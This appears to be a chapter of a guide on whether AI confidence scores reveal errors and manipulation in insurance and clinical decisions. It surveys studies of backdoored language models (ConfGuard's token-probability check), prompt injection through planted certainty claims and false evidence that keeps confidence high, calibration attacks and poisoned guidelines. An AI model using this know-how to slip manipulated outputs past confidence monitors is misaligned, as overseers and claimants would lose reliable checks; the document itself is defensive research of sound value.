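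Bao and colleagues also tested whether confidence would fall when the evidence got worse. In one test they withheld each patient's history, and in another they replaced the decisive test results with normal findings.

| Records | Diagnoses right | Cases accepted | Accepted cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.5% | 49.7% | about 98.5% |
| History withheld | 59.4% | 35.1% | 97.5% |
| Key results replaced with normal ones | 22.2% | 4.2% | 84.3% |

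Confidence fell sharply when the evidence was poor. With the key results replaced, Decision2Care got about 425 of the 546 diagnoses wrong but accepted only about 4 of those errors, roughly as many as with complete records. However, it accepted only about 23 diagnoses in total, so a larger share of them were wrong. An insurer that looked only at the number of accepted errors would miss this drop in reliability, but the fall in coverage would be obvious.

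Replacing abnormal results with normal ones removes evidence for the right disease without adding evidence for a particular wrong one, so it doesn't test an attacker who tries to make a wrong diagnosis look convincing. The four confident errors on the original records suggest how a wrong diagnosis could come to look convincing by accident. Bao and colleagues traced each error to a single imaging report, after which confidence jumped from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. In one case, an ultrasound report described the findings as compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, but the recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis. When they removed the imaging report from each case and repeated the diagnosis, three of the four were correct.

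Bao and colleagues used past records and evaluated confidence only as a way of ranking cases. They say a hospital would need to check calibration and validate the threshold on its own patients.

### When stated confidence hardly changes

Other clinical studies, in which language models stated their confidence as a number, found that confidence was nearly useless for finding errors. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions, made up of 655 exam questions and two rewordings of each. On average, the models stated 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o averaged 64.4% and 59.0%, a gap of 5.4 points. Omar and colleagues call this the largest gap, although their table shows a gap of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Qwen2-7B was more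 confident when it was wrong.

A threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones even when their average scores are close, as long as scores vary little within each group. If every right answer scored 0.96 and every wrong one 0.95, a threshold between them would catch every error. But GPT-4o's scores varied by about 15 points within each group, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If the scores followed a bell curve, the AUROC would have been about 0.60.

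*MedGuards*, a system for finding mistakes in clinical notes, had even less separation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuards*, published in June, used two copies of the model Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro with different instructions. These are the average confidence scores the copies stated, out of 100, on notes where they agreed with each other:

| | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 96.2 | 96.4 |
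| Copy 2 | 95.8 | 95.5 |

Disagreement between the copies was more useful than stated confidence, which was low for hardly any notes. The final answer was wrong on 53% of the notes where the first two copies disagreed and a third had to decide, compared with 20% of the notes where they agreed. Flagging the disagreements would have caught 57 of the system's 217 errors.

A threshold is also hard to set when scores bunch together. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026), Shin, Park and colleagues asked three models to answer patients' questions about radiology reports and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a 9, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 71% a 9, and Grok 4 gave 69% a 10. Reviewing every GPT-4o mini answer rated below 10 would have meant reviewing at least 84% of them, while reviewing only those rated below 8 would have covered almost none.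 Across the three models, 129 of the 146 most serious errors had a confidence of 8 or higher.

All of these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones often do better. In the study of mouth diseases by Abou-Bakr and colleagues, most of Claude Opus 4.7's mistakes were among its few low-confidence cases. Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write a probability for each option, and these probabilities detected its errors with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91 on three benchmarks. But newer models differ. On the harder benchmark for comparing answers, 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors had a stated confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 25% of GPT-6's. An organisation can't infer from GPT-4o's poor results or GPT-6's good ones whether another model's stated confidence is useful.

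### Why some scores rank errors well

A confidence score can find errors only if whatever causes the errors also makes the model less certain. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in October by giving Jev a log of people joining and leaving projects and asking which projects one person belonged to at the end. Jev made more mistakes as the number of changes grew, and the average probability it assigned to the right answer fell to about 0.5 at 16 changes. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.83 on this task and 0.94 on a set of real decision tasks.

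Yang and colleagues then added to the log a one-line summary that left out the latest change. Jev usually followed the outdated summary, even though the log contradicted it. The AUROC fell to 0.53, about the same as guessing. With only two changes, it fell to 0.26, meaning Jev was usually more confident when it followed the wrong summary than when it didn't. The summary made the question look easy, so there was little to lower Jev's confidence.

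The insurer could have the same problem if a claim file includes a note that the policy has lapsed, and nobody updated the note after the customer paid. A model that relies on the note will recommend denial, perhaps with a score of 0.99. Comparing the note with the payment records will catch this error, but reviewing low scores won't. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may also help. In logs of up to about 8,000 tokens, one such model, Qwen3.8-27B, rejected 95% of the outdated summaries when asked to check them, and Jev rejected 70%.

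Persuasive writing can have a similar effect. When Li and colleagues had Jev compare answers written in the same style, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 for finding errors. This fell to 0.76 when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. The AUROC was 0.50 when Jev had to check long answers for false statements without reference material. Jev judged only about half of those answers correctly, yet its average confidence was 0.91.

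Asking the model to say when it needs help is a poor substitute for a threshold. Yang and colleagues gave Jev an extra option to hand the question to a stronger model. Jev chose this option for only 3 of its 40 errors on the real tasks, even though its confidence scores ranked those errors well.

### Passing flagged cases to a stronger model

Human review is expensive, so some organisations send low-confidence cases to a stronger AI model first. In a test by Li and colleagues, Jev passed a comparison to GPT-6 whenever Jev's confidence was below 0.90, a threshold fixed before the test. These cases made up 31.5% of the 1,610 comparisons and contained 85% of Jev's errors. The pair was right on 93.4% of all comparisons, slightly more than the 92.5% for GPT-6 alone. It cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for every comparison.

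A second model can correct an error only if it doesn't make the same one. On the harder of the two benchmarks, Jev made 75 errors in 350 comparisons. GPT-6 got 60 of those 75 right, so the other 15 errors would have remained even if Jev had passed every case to GPT-6. The overlap is much greater among confident errors. Across three benchmarks, Jev gave 2,332 answers a confidence of 1, and about 51 of them were wrong. Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of the 2,332, so sending those cases to GPT-6 would have corrected at most 2 errors.

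Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same pattern when models graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against lists of criteria. On the items where Jev made its most confident errors, three inexpensive language models gave the same wrong grade 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too. Tang and Zheng note that the 96% figure rests on only 84 items, but the full set of tests also showed little benefit from combining models. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of the inexpensive models was at most 2.7 points more accurate than using the best single model, even with the best thresholds picked in hindsight.

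The two studies' results differ partly because their tasks do. Many of the comparisons that GPT-6 corrected involved logic, mathematics or code, where it can work through steps that Jev skips. In the grading study, Jev and all the language models tended to give lower marks than the human graders did, and a stronger model with the same tendency won't correct that. Some of these "errors" may also reflect unwritten conventions that the graders followed.

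The insurer can measure how much the two models' errors overlap before it pays for a second model. Suppose it tests one on the 300 flagged claims in the example, and the model gets 22 of the 34 errors right but makes 5 new mistakes on the other 266. The total falls from 50 errors to 33, with 16 of them in claims that were not flagged. A person who can phone the repair garage may do better, because the garage has information that neither model was given.

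### What a very high score means

In normal use, recommendations with very high confidence scores are usually correct. The insurer's system was right on 97.7% of the claims it scored at 0.99, and Jev was right on 97.8% of the answers it gave a confidence of 1. Flagging unusually high scores would therefore be a poor way to find ordinary errors. In the example, it would send 700 claims to review and find errors in 16 of them, or 2.3%, compared with 5% for claims picked at random. Flagging very low scores is a much better way to find errors. Across the same three benchmarks, Jev was right on only 55% of the answers it scored below 0.6.

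Some of the high-confidence errors may be mistakes in the answer key. When a member of Li's team rechecked a sample of 240 factual judgments without seeing the original labels, Jev's apparent errors fell from 30 to 10. One of the four confident errors in Decision2Care is also debatable. The system diagnosed internal bleeding, which a scan had found the day after surgery, while the hospital had recorded the gallbladder disease that led to the operation. The insurer should recheck its 16 confident errors before attributing them to the model.

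No threshold can separate the remaining errors from correct recommendations with the same score. Finding those errors takes information that isn't in the score, such as the original invoice or the decisions on similar past claims.

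## Testing whether confidence reveals manipulation

Low confidence scores help find ordinary errors, but an attacker may be able to change a recommendation without lowering its score. Researchers have therefore tested manipulation separately by tampering with models or their inputs and comparing the scores with those on clean cases. The best results come from language models with backdoors, which can be detected because their confidence stays too high for an unusually long time.

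### Steady confidence from a backdoor

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied language models with a backdoor that makes them write one fixed piece of text whenever a trigger appears. Every poisoned training example has the same output. If 10% of 10,000 training examples are poisoned and the model goes through the data three times, the planted text appears 3,000 times and each clean answer only 3 times. Earlier research had found that a model was extremely likely to reproduce text that appeared 359 times in its training data.

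Ordinary writing can usually continue in several ways. After "We have decided to", a letter to a claimant might continue with "approve", "pay" or "accept", so even the most likely next token has a fairly low probability. Wang and colleagues call such places branch points. The model has memorised the planted text word for word, so that text has no branch points and the probability of each token stays close to 1.

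ConfGuard looks for this pattern while the model writes:

1. Start a counter at zero.
2. Read the probability of each new token. If it is above 0.99, add 1 to the counter. Otherwise, reset the counter to zero.
3. If the counter goes above 10, stop the model and flag the output.
4. If the model finishes, or reaches 50 tokens, without a flag, accept the output.

The check raises a flag after 11 tokens in a row with probabilities above 0.99, and a single token at 0.98 restarts the count. It needs only the probability of each token written, and it added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds.

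Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three open models, using five backdoor attacks with different triggers. They poisoned 10% of the training data. In the main experiment, the planted text was a computer command. Half of the test inputs contained a trigger. Each cell below gives the true-positive rate and then the false-positive rate, averaged over the five attacks. SIQA and CommonsenseQA are sets of multiple-choice questions, and UltraChat contains chatbot conversations.

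| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 99.43% / 1.65% | 99.30% / 5.27% | 97.00% / 7.77% |
| DeepSeek | 99.79% / 9.42% | 99.66% / 3.79% | 97.74% / 8.74% |
| Qwen | 99.69% / 1.44% | 98.79% / 6.02% | 94.06% / 18.58% |

ConfGuard caught nearly all the planted outputs, but its false-positive rate varied a lot. For one attack on Qwen that planted a web address, the rate was 60% on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already seen this dataset or similar questions in its earlier training, which would make it unusually confident on clean questions. Even a false-positive rate of 1.65% would mean about 165 false flags a day for the insurer, which has only 2 manipulated claims to find.

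ConfGuard assumes the model has memorised a long, fixed text. On CommonsenseQA, its true-positive rate was lower when less of the training data was poisoned, and approached 100% only when about 15% was poisoned. The planted texts were also the same every time, so the results don't show how well it would detect a backdoor whose output varies.

When a system answers only "approve" or "deny", ConfGuard's counter can never reach 11, because the answer is a token or two long. A lower limit wouldn't help, because clean answers are often just as confident. In the insurer's test sample, 700 of the 1,000 claims had a score of 0.99. The difference in repetition also disappears, since "approve" is the right answer to thousands of clean training examples. A typed decision model doesn't write any tokens, so ConfGuard has nothing to count.

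The check could still be useful if the system also writes a letter or an explanation. The insurer would first have to exclude its own standard paragraphs, because a model exposed to the same appeals notice thousands of times may reproduce it with the same steady confidence as it would a planted text.

### False claims in the input

Many attackers can't alter the model but can add text to the file it reads. In *Too Fast to Doubt* (November 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues tested how such text affects four typed decision models: two versions of Jev, Microsoft-Decision-1, and GPT-6 Luna in OpenAI's Decisions API. They made 1,440 arithmetic tasks, each on a simulated web page. Each page showed records (such as A = 2 and B = 3), a comment from an outsider, and two to four answer buttons. The model had to answer a question, such as whether A is greater than B, by choosing a button.

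Each task had three versions, which differed only in the comment. The clean comment made no claim about the answer, the second stated a false answer, and the third misstated what the records meant, so that a wrong answer would follow from them. In an insurance claim, the second comment might give the wrong total for an invoice, and the third might give the wrong currency. The records never changed, so the model could always work out the right answer.

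This table gives each model's accuracy, followed by its mean confidence:

| Model | Clean | False answer | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8% / 93.0% | 36.8% / 83.4% | 36.6% / 76.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5% / 95.4% | 80.5% / 86.5% | 27.2% / 79.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna (Decisions) | 79.0% / 76.6% | 33.8% / 79.4% | 45.0% / 54.8% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 93.6% / 90.4% | 43.0% / 89.3% | 40.4% / 79.0% |

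The false comments reduced accuracy much more than confidence. The four models' average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.026 on clean pages to 0.367 with false answers and 0.361 with false evidence. GPT-6 Luna was slightly more confident with false answers than on clean pages, even though its accuracy fell by more than half.

These increases are large because every page in the attacked sets had a false comment. ECE is an average, so it would barely change if only 2 claims in 10,000 were manipulated.

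The score on an individual case was only slightly more helpful. On tasks a model got right on the clean page, a false comment lowered the probability of the right button in 87% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the type of comment. But the insurer sees only one version of each claim, so it can't see that drop. When a model switched to a wrong button, its confidence was often high. In six of the eight combinations of model and comment type, most of these wrong decisions had a confidence of at least 0.8. For Jev 1.13, the share was 75% with false answers and 67% with false evidence. The two exceptions were Jev 1.14 with false answers (48%) and GPT-6 Luna with false evidence (16%).

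A stricter threshold made the accepted decisions less reliable. These are the wrong decisions among those that Jev 1.13 made with enough confidence to be accepted:

| Threshold | Clean | False answer | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 of 1,251 (0.7%) | 696 of 924 (75%) | 586 of 700 (84%) |
| 0.95 | 2 of 1,091 (0.2%) | 464 of 484 (96%) | 317 of 350 (91%) |

Raising the threshold to 0.95 rejected some of the wrong decisions on attacked pages, but it rejected a larger share of the right ones. With false answers, the number of right decisions accepted fell from 228 to 20. Jev was usually more confident when the comment had misled it than when it hadn't, and the AUROC estimated from the counts is about 0.24.

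The same counts show how well low confidence would work as a flag for manipulation. Reviewing every decision with confidence below 0.80 would catch 24% of the wrong decisions caused by false answers and 36% of those caused by false evidence, but it would also send 13% of clean decisions to review. The wrong decisions caught include a few that Jev would have got wrong anyway. A threshold of 0.95 would catch 49% and 65%, but it would send 24% of clean decisions to review. Flagging low confidence is better than picking cases at random, but it sends many clean decisions to review and still misses many attacks.

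Comments with false answers misled the models most on hard tasks, where the model couldn't easily do the sum and the comment supplied a result. False evidence worked best on easy tasks, because the model did the sum correctly with the wrong numbers. Of the tasks Jev 1.13 had originally got right, false evidence led it to a confident wrong decision on 66% at the easiest level and 11% at the hardest. For false answers, the share rose from 26% to 65%.

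Unlike the normal test results that lowered Decision2Care's confidence, a false comment gives the model a specific wrong answer or a way to calculate one.

### Letting the model reason first

Li, Wu and colleagues got much better results by letting the model reason briefly before it answered. On 48 of the tasks, they compared GPT-6 Luna in the Decisions API with the ordinary chat version, which uses the same base model. Both were told to weigh outside claims against the records. The Decisions version got 38.5% of the attacked inputs right, while the chat version, on its lowest reasoning setting, got 95.8% right. The chat version wrote about 28 tokens of reasoning on average and took 1.94 seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for the Decisions version.

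Reasoning accounts for only about half of that improvement. The chat version still got 68.8% right with reasoning switched off. The tasks were also unusually easy to check, because the correct figures were on the same page as the false comment. If a claimant forges every document in a file, the model has no correct figures to check against.

Instructions without reasoning had mixed effects. Telling Jev 1.13 to ignore all outside information reduced the attacks' success rate from 61.6% to 10.1%, but an insurer can't ignore everything claimants send. Telling it to treat outside information cautiously reduced the success rate of false answers from 62% to 44%, but increased the success rate of false evidence from 61% to 67%, apparently because the instruction led the model to consider the false explanation.

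### A test in which injection rarely worked

*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026), an earlier study of Jev, had much more reassuring results. It used 510 cases adapted from InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on AI assistants that use software tools. In each case, a user makes a request, and a tool returns a result containing a planted instruction to take a harmful action. Jev 1.13 had to choose whether to finish the user's task, use the same tool again or take the attacker's action.

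Jev chose the attacker's action in 9 of the 510 cases (1.8%). On average, the planted instructions raised the probability of that action by only 0.043. Wu and Lim then simulated an attacker who could see Jev's probabilities and make 24 further attempts at each case. This raised the number of successful attacks to 18 (3.5%).

Sending every decision with confidence below 0.7 to review would have caught more than 90% of the successful attack runs. Wu and Lim ran each final attack five times, for a total of 2,550 runs. Jev took the attacker's action with a confidence of 0.7 or more in only 5 runs, all from the same case, and with lower confidence in at least 53 others. The amount of unnecessary review would depend on how many clean decisions also fell below 0.7.

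Both studies used Jev 1.13, so differences between models don't explain why injection succeeded in about 2% to 4% of cases in one and about 60% in the other. The content of the planted text is a more likely reason. In Wu and Lim's cases, it was an instruction to do something unrelated to the user's request, and finishing the original task remained an obvious alternative. In the arithmetic tasks, it was a wrong answer to the user's question, so choosing the wrong button still looked like doing the task.

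The surrounding text also seems to have affected whether attacks succeeded. In 468 of Wu and Lim's cases, the planted instruction was part of a longer tool result and Jev clearly preferred a safe action before the attacker began revising the text. Only 1 of those attacks succeeded. In the other 42 cases, either the planted text made up most of the result or Jev had no clear preference for a safe action. Of those attacks, 17 succeeded. Across all the cases, 14 of the 18 successful attacks involved the same harmful action, dispatching emergency services.

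A claimant who wants an approval would probably write about the claim itself, so the insurer's risk is closer to the one in the arithmetic study. Wu and Lim's results are more relevant to attacks that try to make the system do something outside its job, such as sending customer data elsewhere.

A newer model may resist one type of attack better and another worse. Li, Wu and colleagues found that false answers succeeded 19% of the time against Jev 1.14, down from 62% against Jev 1.13. False evidence succeeded 71% of the time, up from 61%.

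### Good ranking with poor detection

A confidence check can miss many manipulated answers even if it usually ranks them below clean ones. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested this in November with three language models and two typed decision models that sorted news articles into four topics. They added 15 different texts, each naming a wrong topic, to each of 200 articles. On every system, low confidence distinguished the manipulated answers from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.92 or 0.93.

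They then set a threshold for each system that would flag about 5% of clean articles, and tested it on new articles with two planted notes. One presented the wrong topic as already verified. The other also claimed that the topic was certain. In the larger of two runs on news articles, "changed" is the share of answers that the note switched to the wrong topic, and "missed" is the share of those changed answers that the check didn't flag:

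| System | Plain note: changed | Plain note: missed | Certainty claim: changed | Certainty claim: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 36% | 100% | 95% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 2 of 2 | 75% | 77% |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 68% | 16% | 59% |

The AUROC could be high while detection rates were poor because the language models gave most clean answers a probability close to 1. A check allowed to flag only 5% of clean answers therefore needed a low threshold, between 0.62 and 0.72 in the smaller run. A manipulated answer scoring 0.73 ranked as more suspicious than nearly all clean answers but still passed.

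Claiming certainty made the problem much worse. In the smaller run, the language models' manipulated answers had a median confidence between 0.96 and 0.99, which is normal for a clean article. The results were similar when the systems classified film reviews as positive or negative. *JevAdvBench* (Yao and colleagues, 2026), which tested attacks on twelve typed decision models, also found that attacked requests can pass a check that accepts only high-confidence answers.

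The share of attacks missed also depended heavily on which clean cases were used to set the threshold. When Yao and colleagues repeatedly set GPT-6 Luna's threshold using 100 random clean articles, the check usually missed between 24% and 64% of plain-note attacks. An insurer testing such a check should use several hundred clean claims and repeat the calculation on random subsets. It should also include attacks by someone who knows that the check uses confidence, because testing only the plain note would make the check look much better than it is.

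As with ordinary errors, a second model helped only if it didn't make the same mistake. When the certainty claim had changed one language model's answer, another language model chose the same wrong topic at least 99% of the time, while Jev 1.14 did so only 10% to 12% of the time. A check that flagged any answer with low confidence or that differed from Jev's missed 22 of 192 manipulated answers from Kimi-K3 and 23 of 193 from Qwen3.8-Flash. The check was too strict for GPT-6 Luna, because disagreement with Jev alone flagged 6% of clean articles, above the 5% limit.

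Clear rules about the input were more effective than monitoring the confidence score. Yao and colleagues put markers around each article and told the language models to treat the text between them as data and ignore any instructions in it. When these rules were in the system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer's instructions, the certainty claim changed only 1% to 3% of the models' answers. When the rules came after the question, the claim changed 33% of one model's answers. The insurer could use similar rules for claim files, though they may be less effective against a false invoice total, because the total is data the model is supposed to read.

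### Altered guidelines

An attacker can also change the reference material that a model relies on. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 500 invented hospital cases that a doctor had reviewed. For each case, a model saw an authentic medical guideline and a version with a single harmful or misleading change, such as a missing drug warning or a wrong dose. The model had to choose the more trustworthy version and give its confidence from 0 to 1.

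The models chose the authentic guideline in 59.4% of the 10,500 tests, compared with 50% for guessing. Their choices depended heavily on order, as they were right 82.3% of the time when the authentic version came first and 36.7% when it came second. They chose the altered guideline in 61.7% of tests when it was missing a drug warning, but in only 11.9% when it was marked as out of date. A reader can see an outdated label on the page, but would notice a missing warning only by comparing the two texts or knowing it should be there.

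Average confidence was 0.747 for right choices and 0.654 for wrong ones. This gap is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.28 within each group. If the scores followed a bell curve, the AUROC would be about 0.59. Only GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek Reasoner had significantly higher confidence when they were right. The difference was fairly large for GPT-4.1, so confidence may be a useful signal for a few models even if it isn't for most.

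Many wrong choices had a confidence of at least 0.90. Omar and colleagues give the share as 35.5% in their results and 44.3% in their discussion. For GPT-4.1-Nano, the share was 85.1%. In about two-thirds of all wrong choices, the model's explanation was that the guidelines were equivalent or had no meaningful difference.

Detecting a changed guideline could be harder in practice. The models in this test had access to the authentic version, but an attacker who replaces a guideline in a hospital's database may leave the model nothing to compare it with. The hospital can still detect the replacement by comparing the file with a protected copy, whatever confidence the model reports.

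### Attacks on the score itself

An attacker can also change the score without changing the recommendation. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) demonstrated this in *Calibration Attacks* by slightly altering images. One of their classifiers was right on 88.1% of a standard set of photographs, with an average confidence of 91.6%. One attack reduced the average confidence to 46.5%, and another raised it to 99.6%. Neither attack changed the predicted labels, so accuracy stayed the same.

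Measuring calibration wouldn't reliably reveal such an attack. Lowering the scores greatly increased ECE, from 0.052 to 0.540 for that classifier. But raising them reduced ECE in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. The models were already very accurate, so pushing nearly all their scores towards 1 brought average confidence closer to accuracy. The insurer's report could show better calibration while wrong recommendations scored high enough to skip review.

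Detectors designed to detect altered images also performed poorly. On the same photographs, one detector had an AUROC of 1.00 for ordinary attacks that change the label, but 0.71 for attacks that lowered confidence and 0.52 for attacks that raised it.

A backdoor can have a similar effect on a language model. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, trained four models to spread their probabilities almost evenly across the answers to a multiple-choice question when a trigger appeared. They designed the backdoor to leave each model's top answer unchanged. With the simplest trigger, uncertainty increased on 100% of test questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth. This measure counts any increase, however small. In a claims system, such a backdoor could send large numbers of sound recommendations to review, leaving staff less time for the ones that are wrong.

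Confidence that a model states in words is also easy to disturb. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that changing the wording of a prompt could reduce average stated confidence by up to 30%, though the typical effect was smaller. One method that replaced words with synonyms lowered it by 5.8 points on average across two older models, three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence. It also changed 22% of the answers that were originally correct. Most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made things worse.

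### How the score changes with each type of manipulation

The effect depends on what the attacker changes and what the planted material claims:

| Manipulation | Typical effect on confidence |
|---|---|
| Backdoor that writes a long, fixed text | Raises it and keeps it high for many tokens |
| Planted text that claims certainty | Keeps it high on language models, within the normal range for clean cases |
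| Planted text that only states a wrong answer | Usually lowers it, but often not below the threshold |
| False evidence | Usually lowers it, but many wrong answers stay above 0.8 |
| Instruction unrelated to the task | Changes it little, and the rare successes mostly have low confidence |
| Altered guideline | Makes little difference between right and wrong choices in most models |
| Attack on the score itself | Raises or lowers it while the recommendation stays the same |
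| False score inserted by other software | Replaces it with any number the attacker chooses |

A check for low scores will catch some of these manipulations, and an insurer that reviews low scores for ordinary errors already has this protection. But the insurer can't treat a high score as evidence that nobody has tampered with a claim. Flagging high scores as well wouldn't solve this, because an attacker could aim for a score in between.

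## Building a check against similar past cases

A past-case check estimates how often staff made the recommended decision on similar claims, and flags the recommendation if they rarely did. It works without the model's confidence score.

The check has to flag unusual decisions rather than unusual cases. Ordinary anomaly detection tends to pick out patients with a rare disease or combination of symptoms, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting*. In insurance, approving a claim for a stolen harp may be normal even though the claim is unusual, while denying an ordinary £300 claim for a cracked phone screen may be strange.

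### Choosing the past cases

The insurer first chooses which past claims to use as reference cases. Staff should have decided these claims themselves, under rules that still apply. If the insurer started covering flooded basements in March, its February denials don't show how to decide a basement claim in April. When an appeal has overturned a decision, the case store should show the final outcome. Even then, some records may be wrong or tampered with.

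A longer period gives the check more cases and therefore closer matches, but it also includes decisions that reflect older habits. The insurer can compare periods by measuring how well one, two or five years of earlier claims predict recent staff decisions.

### Describing a case and measuring distance

Next, the insurer chooses the facts that describe each claim, such as the type of damage, the amount and the age of the policy. Each fact should affect the decision and have been available to staff when they made it. The facts shouldn't include whether the claimant later appealed or what the AI system recommended. Where possible, they should come from the insurer's own records, so that text planted in an invoice can't also change which past claims look similar.

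Some facts should match exactly. A claim on a home policy needs comparing only with other home claims under the same cover. For the remaining facts, a common measure of distance is

distance = √(sum over facts of weight × (difference ÷ standard deviation)²)

Dividing each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much a fact varies between claims, puts pounds and years on the same scale. Suppose the new claim is for £2,000 on a policy held for 4 years, the standard deviations are £1,000 and 4 years, and both weights are 1. A past claim for £2,500 on a 4-year-old policy has a distance of 0.5, and one for £2,000 on an 8-year-old policy has a distance of 1. Without the division, the distances would be 500 and 4, and the second claim would look much closer than the first.

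For a fact with no natural order, such as the type of damage, the difference can be 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. For free text, a language model can produce an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Embeddings are good at finding claims about the same subject, but they can miss the detail that decides the outcome. Two letters about burst pipes may have nearly the same embedding even though one mentions that the pipe had leaked for a year, which might void the cover. It's safer to record such details as separate facts.

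The weights can come from experienced staff or from a test on past claims. In the test, the insurer tries different weights, predicts the outcome of each held-out claim from the nearest reference cases, and keeps the weights that predict best. Facts that don't affect the decision should have a weight of zero, because otherwise they make relevant cases count as less similar.

### From 20 neighbours to a flag

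The check then calculates the distance from the new claim to every reference case and keeps the nearest ones, say 20. Suppose the system recommends denying the claim, but staff approved 19 of these 20 neighbours and denied 1. The raw share of denials is 5%. A smoothed estimate adds one imaginary case for each possible decision:

chance of denial = (1 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) = 9.1%

With three possible decisions, the divisor would be 20 + 3. Smoothing prevents a small sample from producing an estimate of zero and makes estimates less extreme when there are fewer cases. With two possible decisions, if staff had denied none of 20 similar claims, the estimated chance of denial would be 4.5%. If they had denied none of 5, it would be 14%.

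The departure score is 1 minus this chance, or 0.909 in the example. If the insurer flags any recommendation with a chance below 10%, it flags this one. With 20 neighbours and two options, the three lowest possible estimates are 4.5%, 9.1% and 13.6%, so limits of 10% and 13% flag the same claims.

Twenty cases give only a rough estimate. With 1 denial in 20, the true denial rate for such claims could plausibly be from 0.1% to 25%. Using 100 neighbours would narrow that range, but the hundredth most similar claim may not be very similar. The insurer can choose the number of neighbours the same way it chooses the weights, by testing which value best predicts held-out decisions.

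Every claim has 20 nearest neighbours, even one that resembles nothing in the store, so the insurer also needs to set a maximum distance. When too few cases fall within it, the check should report a lack of close precedents, since the neighbours' outcomes would be poor evidence for or against the AI's recommendation. *A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* describes a design in which the system withholds an AI prediction if the material it retrieves isn't similar enough. An insurer would probably prefer to send claims without close precedents to a person.

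### How often ordinary decisions score as high

A departure score of 0.909 is hard to interpret without knowing how often ordinary decisions score that high. A conformal p-value supplies this. The insurer takes a separate set of past staff decisions, called calibration cases, and calculates each one's departure score against the same reference cases. Then

p = (calibration cases with a score at least as high + 1) ÷ (all calibration cases + 1)

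If 24 of 999 calibration cases score at least as high as the new recommendation, p is (24 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.025. The 1 added to each number counts the new case itself.

As with a conformal threshold on confidence, this works only if the new decision comes from the same source as the old ones. If so, the new decision has at most a 2.5% chance of being among the 25 most extreme. An insurer that flags every p-value of 0.025 or less should expect no more than about 250 flags per 10,000 decisions if the system decides claims just as staff did. The chance that a recommendation is wrong also depends on how common wrong recommendations are and how often they score this high, so a p-value of 0.025 doesn't mean a 97.5% chance of error.

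The number of calibration cases limits how small p can be. With 999 cases, the minimum is 0.001. Ties raise p, because every calibration case with the same score as the new one counts as "at least as high". With 20 neighbours and two options, there are only 21 possible scores, so many calibration cases will tie with the new one.

Suppose 100 of the 999 calibration cases are denials, and these include 20 of the 24 high scores. Among denials alone, p would be 21 ÷ 101, or 0.21, so the new denial is unusual compared with all decisions but not compared with other denials. Using a single p-value for all decisions would put most of the flags on denials, simply because they're rarer. The insurer may want this if wrong denials do more harm than wrong approvals. If not, it can calculate p separately for denials and approvals, which limits the share of ordinary cases it flags in each group.

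### Using a statistical model instead of neighbours

The chance of denial can also come from a statistical model fitted to all the past cases. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results to get a total *z*, and converts it to a probability:

chance of denial = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of −2.3 gives a chance of 9.1%, the same as in the example with 20 neighbours. The departure score and p-value then work as before.

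A model can learn from thousands of cases which facts matter, so it handles long lists of facts better. But it doesn't give a reviewer comparable claims to read, so the insurer may want to retrieve a few neighbours as well. The model may also repeat the AI system's mistakes, especially if both learned from the same decisions and use the same facts. Their agreement is then weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

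### Doctors' decisions after heart surgery

Some of the most detailed evidence for this kind of check comes from hospitals. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Milos Hauskrecht and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh built models from the records of 2,878 heart surgery patients treated between 2002 and 2004, then looked for unusual decisions about 1,608 patients treated in 2005 and 2006.

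The researchers took a snapshot of each patient's record at 8 a.m. every day. Each snapshot contained 9,282 features, such as the lowest platelet count so far and the time since the last order for a drug. For each type of decision, they used at most 15 groups of related features. They used a statistical model to estimate the chance of each medication or laboratory test over the next 24 hours. Their anomaly score was 1 minus the estimated chance of what the doctors actually did, so it measured how far a decision departed from the model's predictions.

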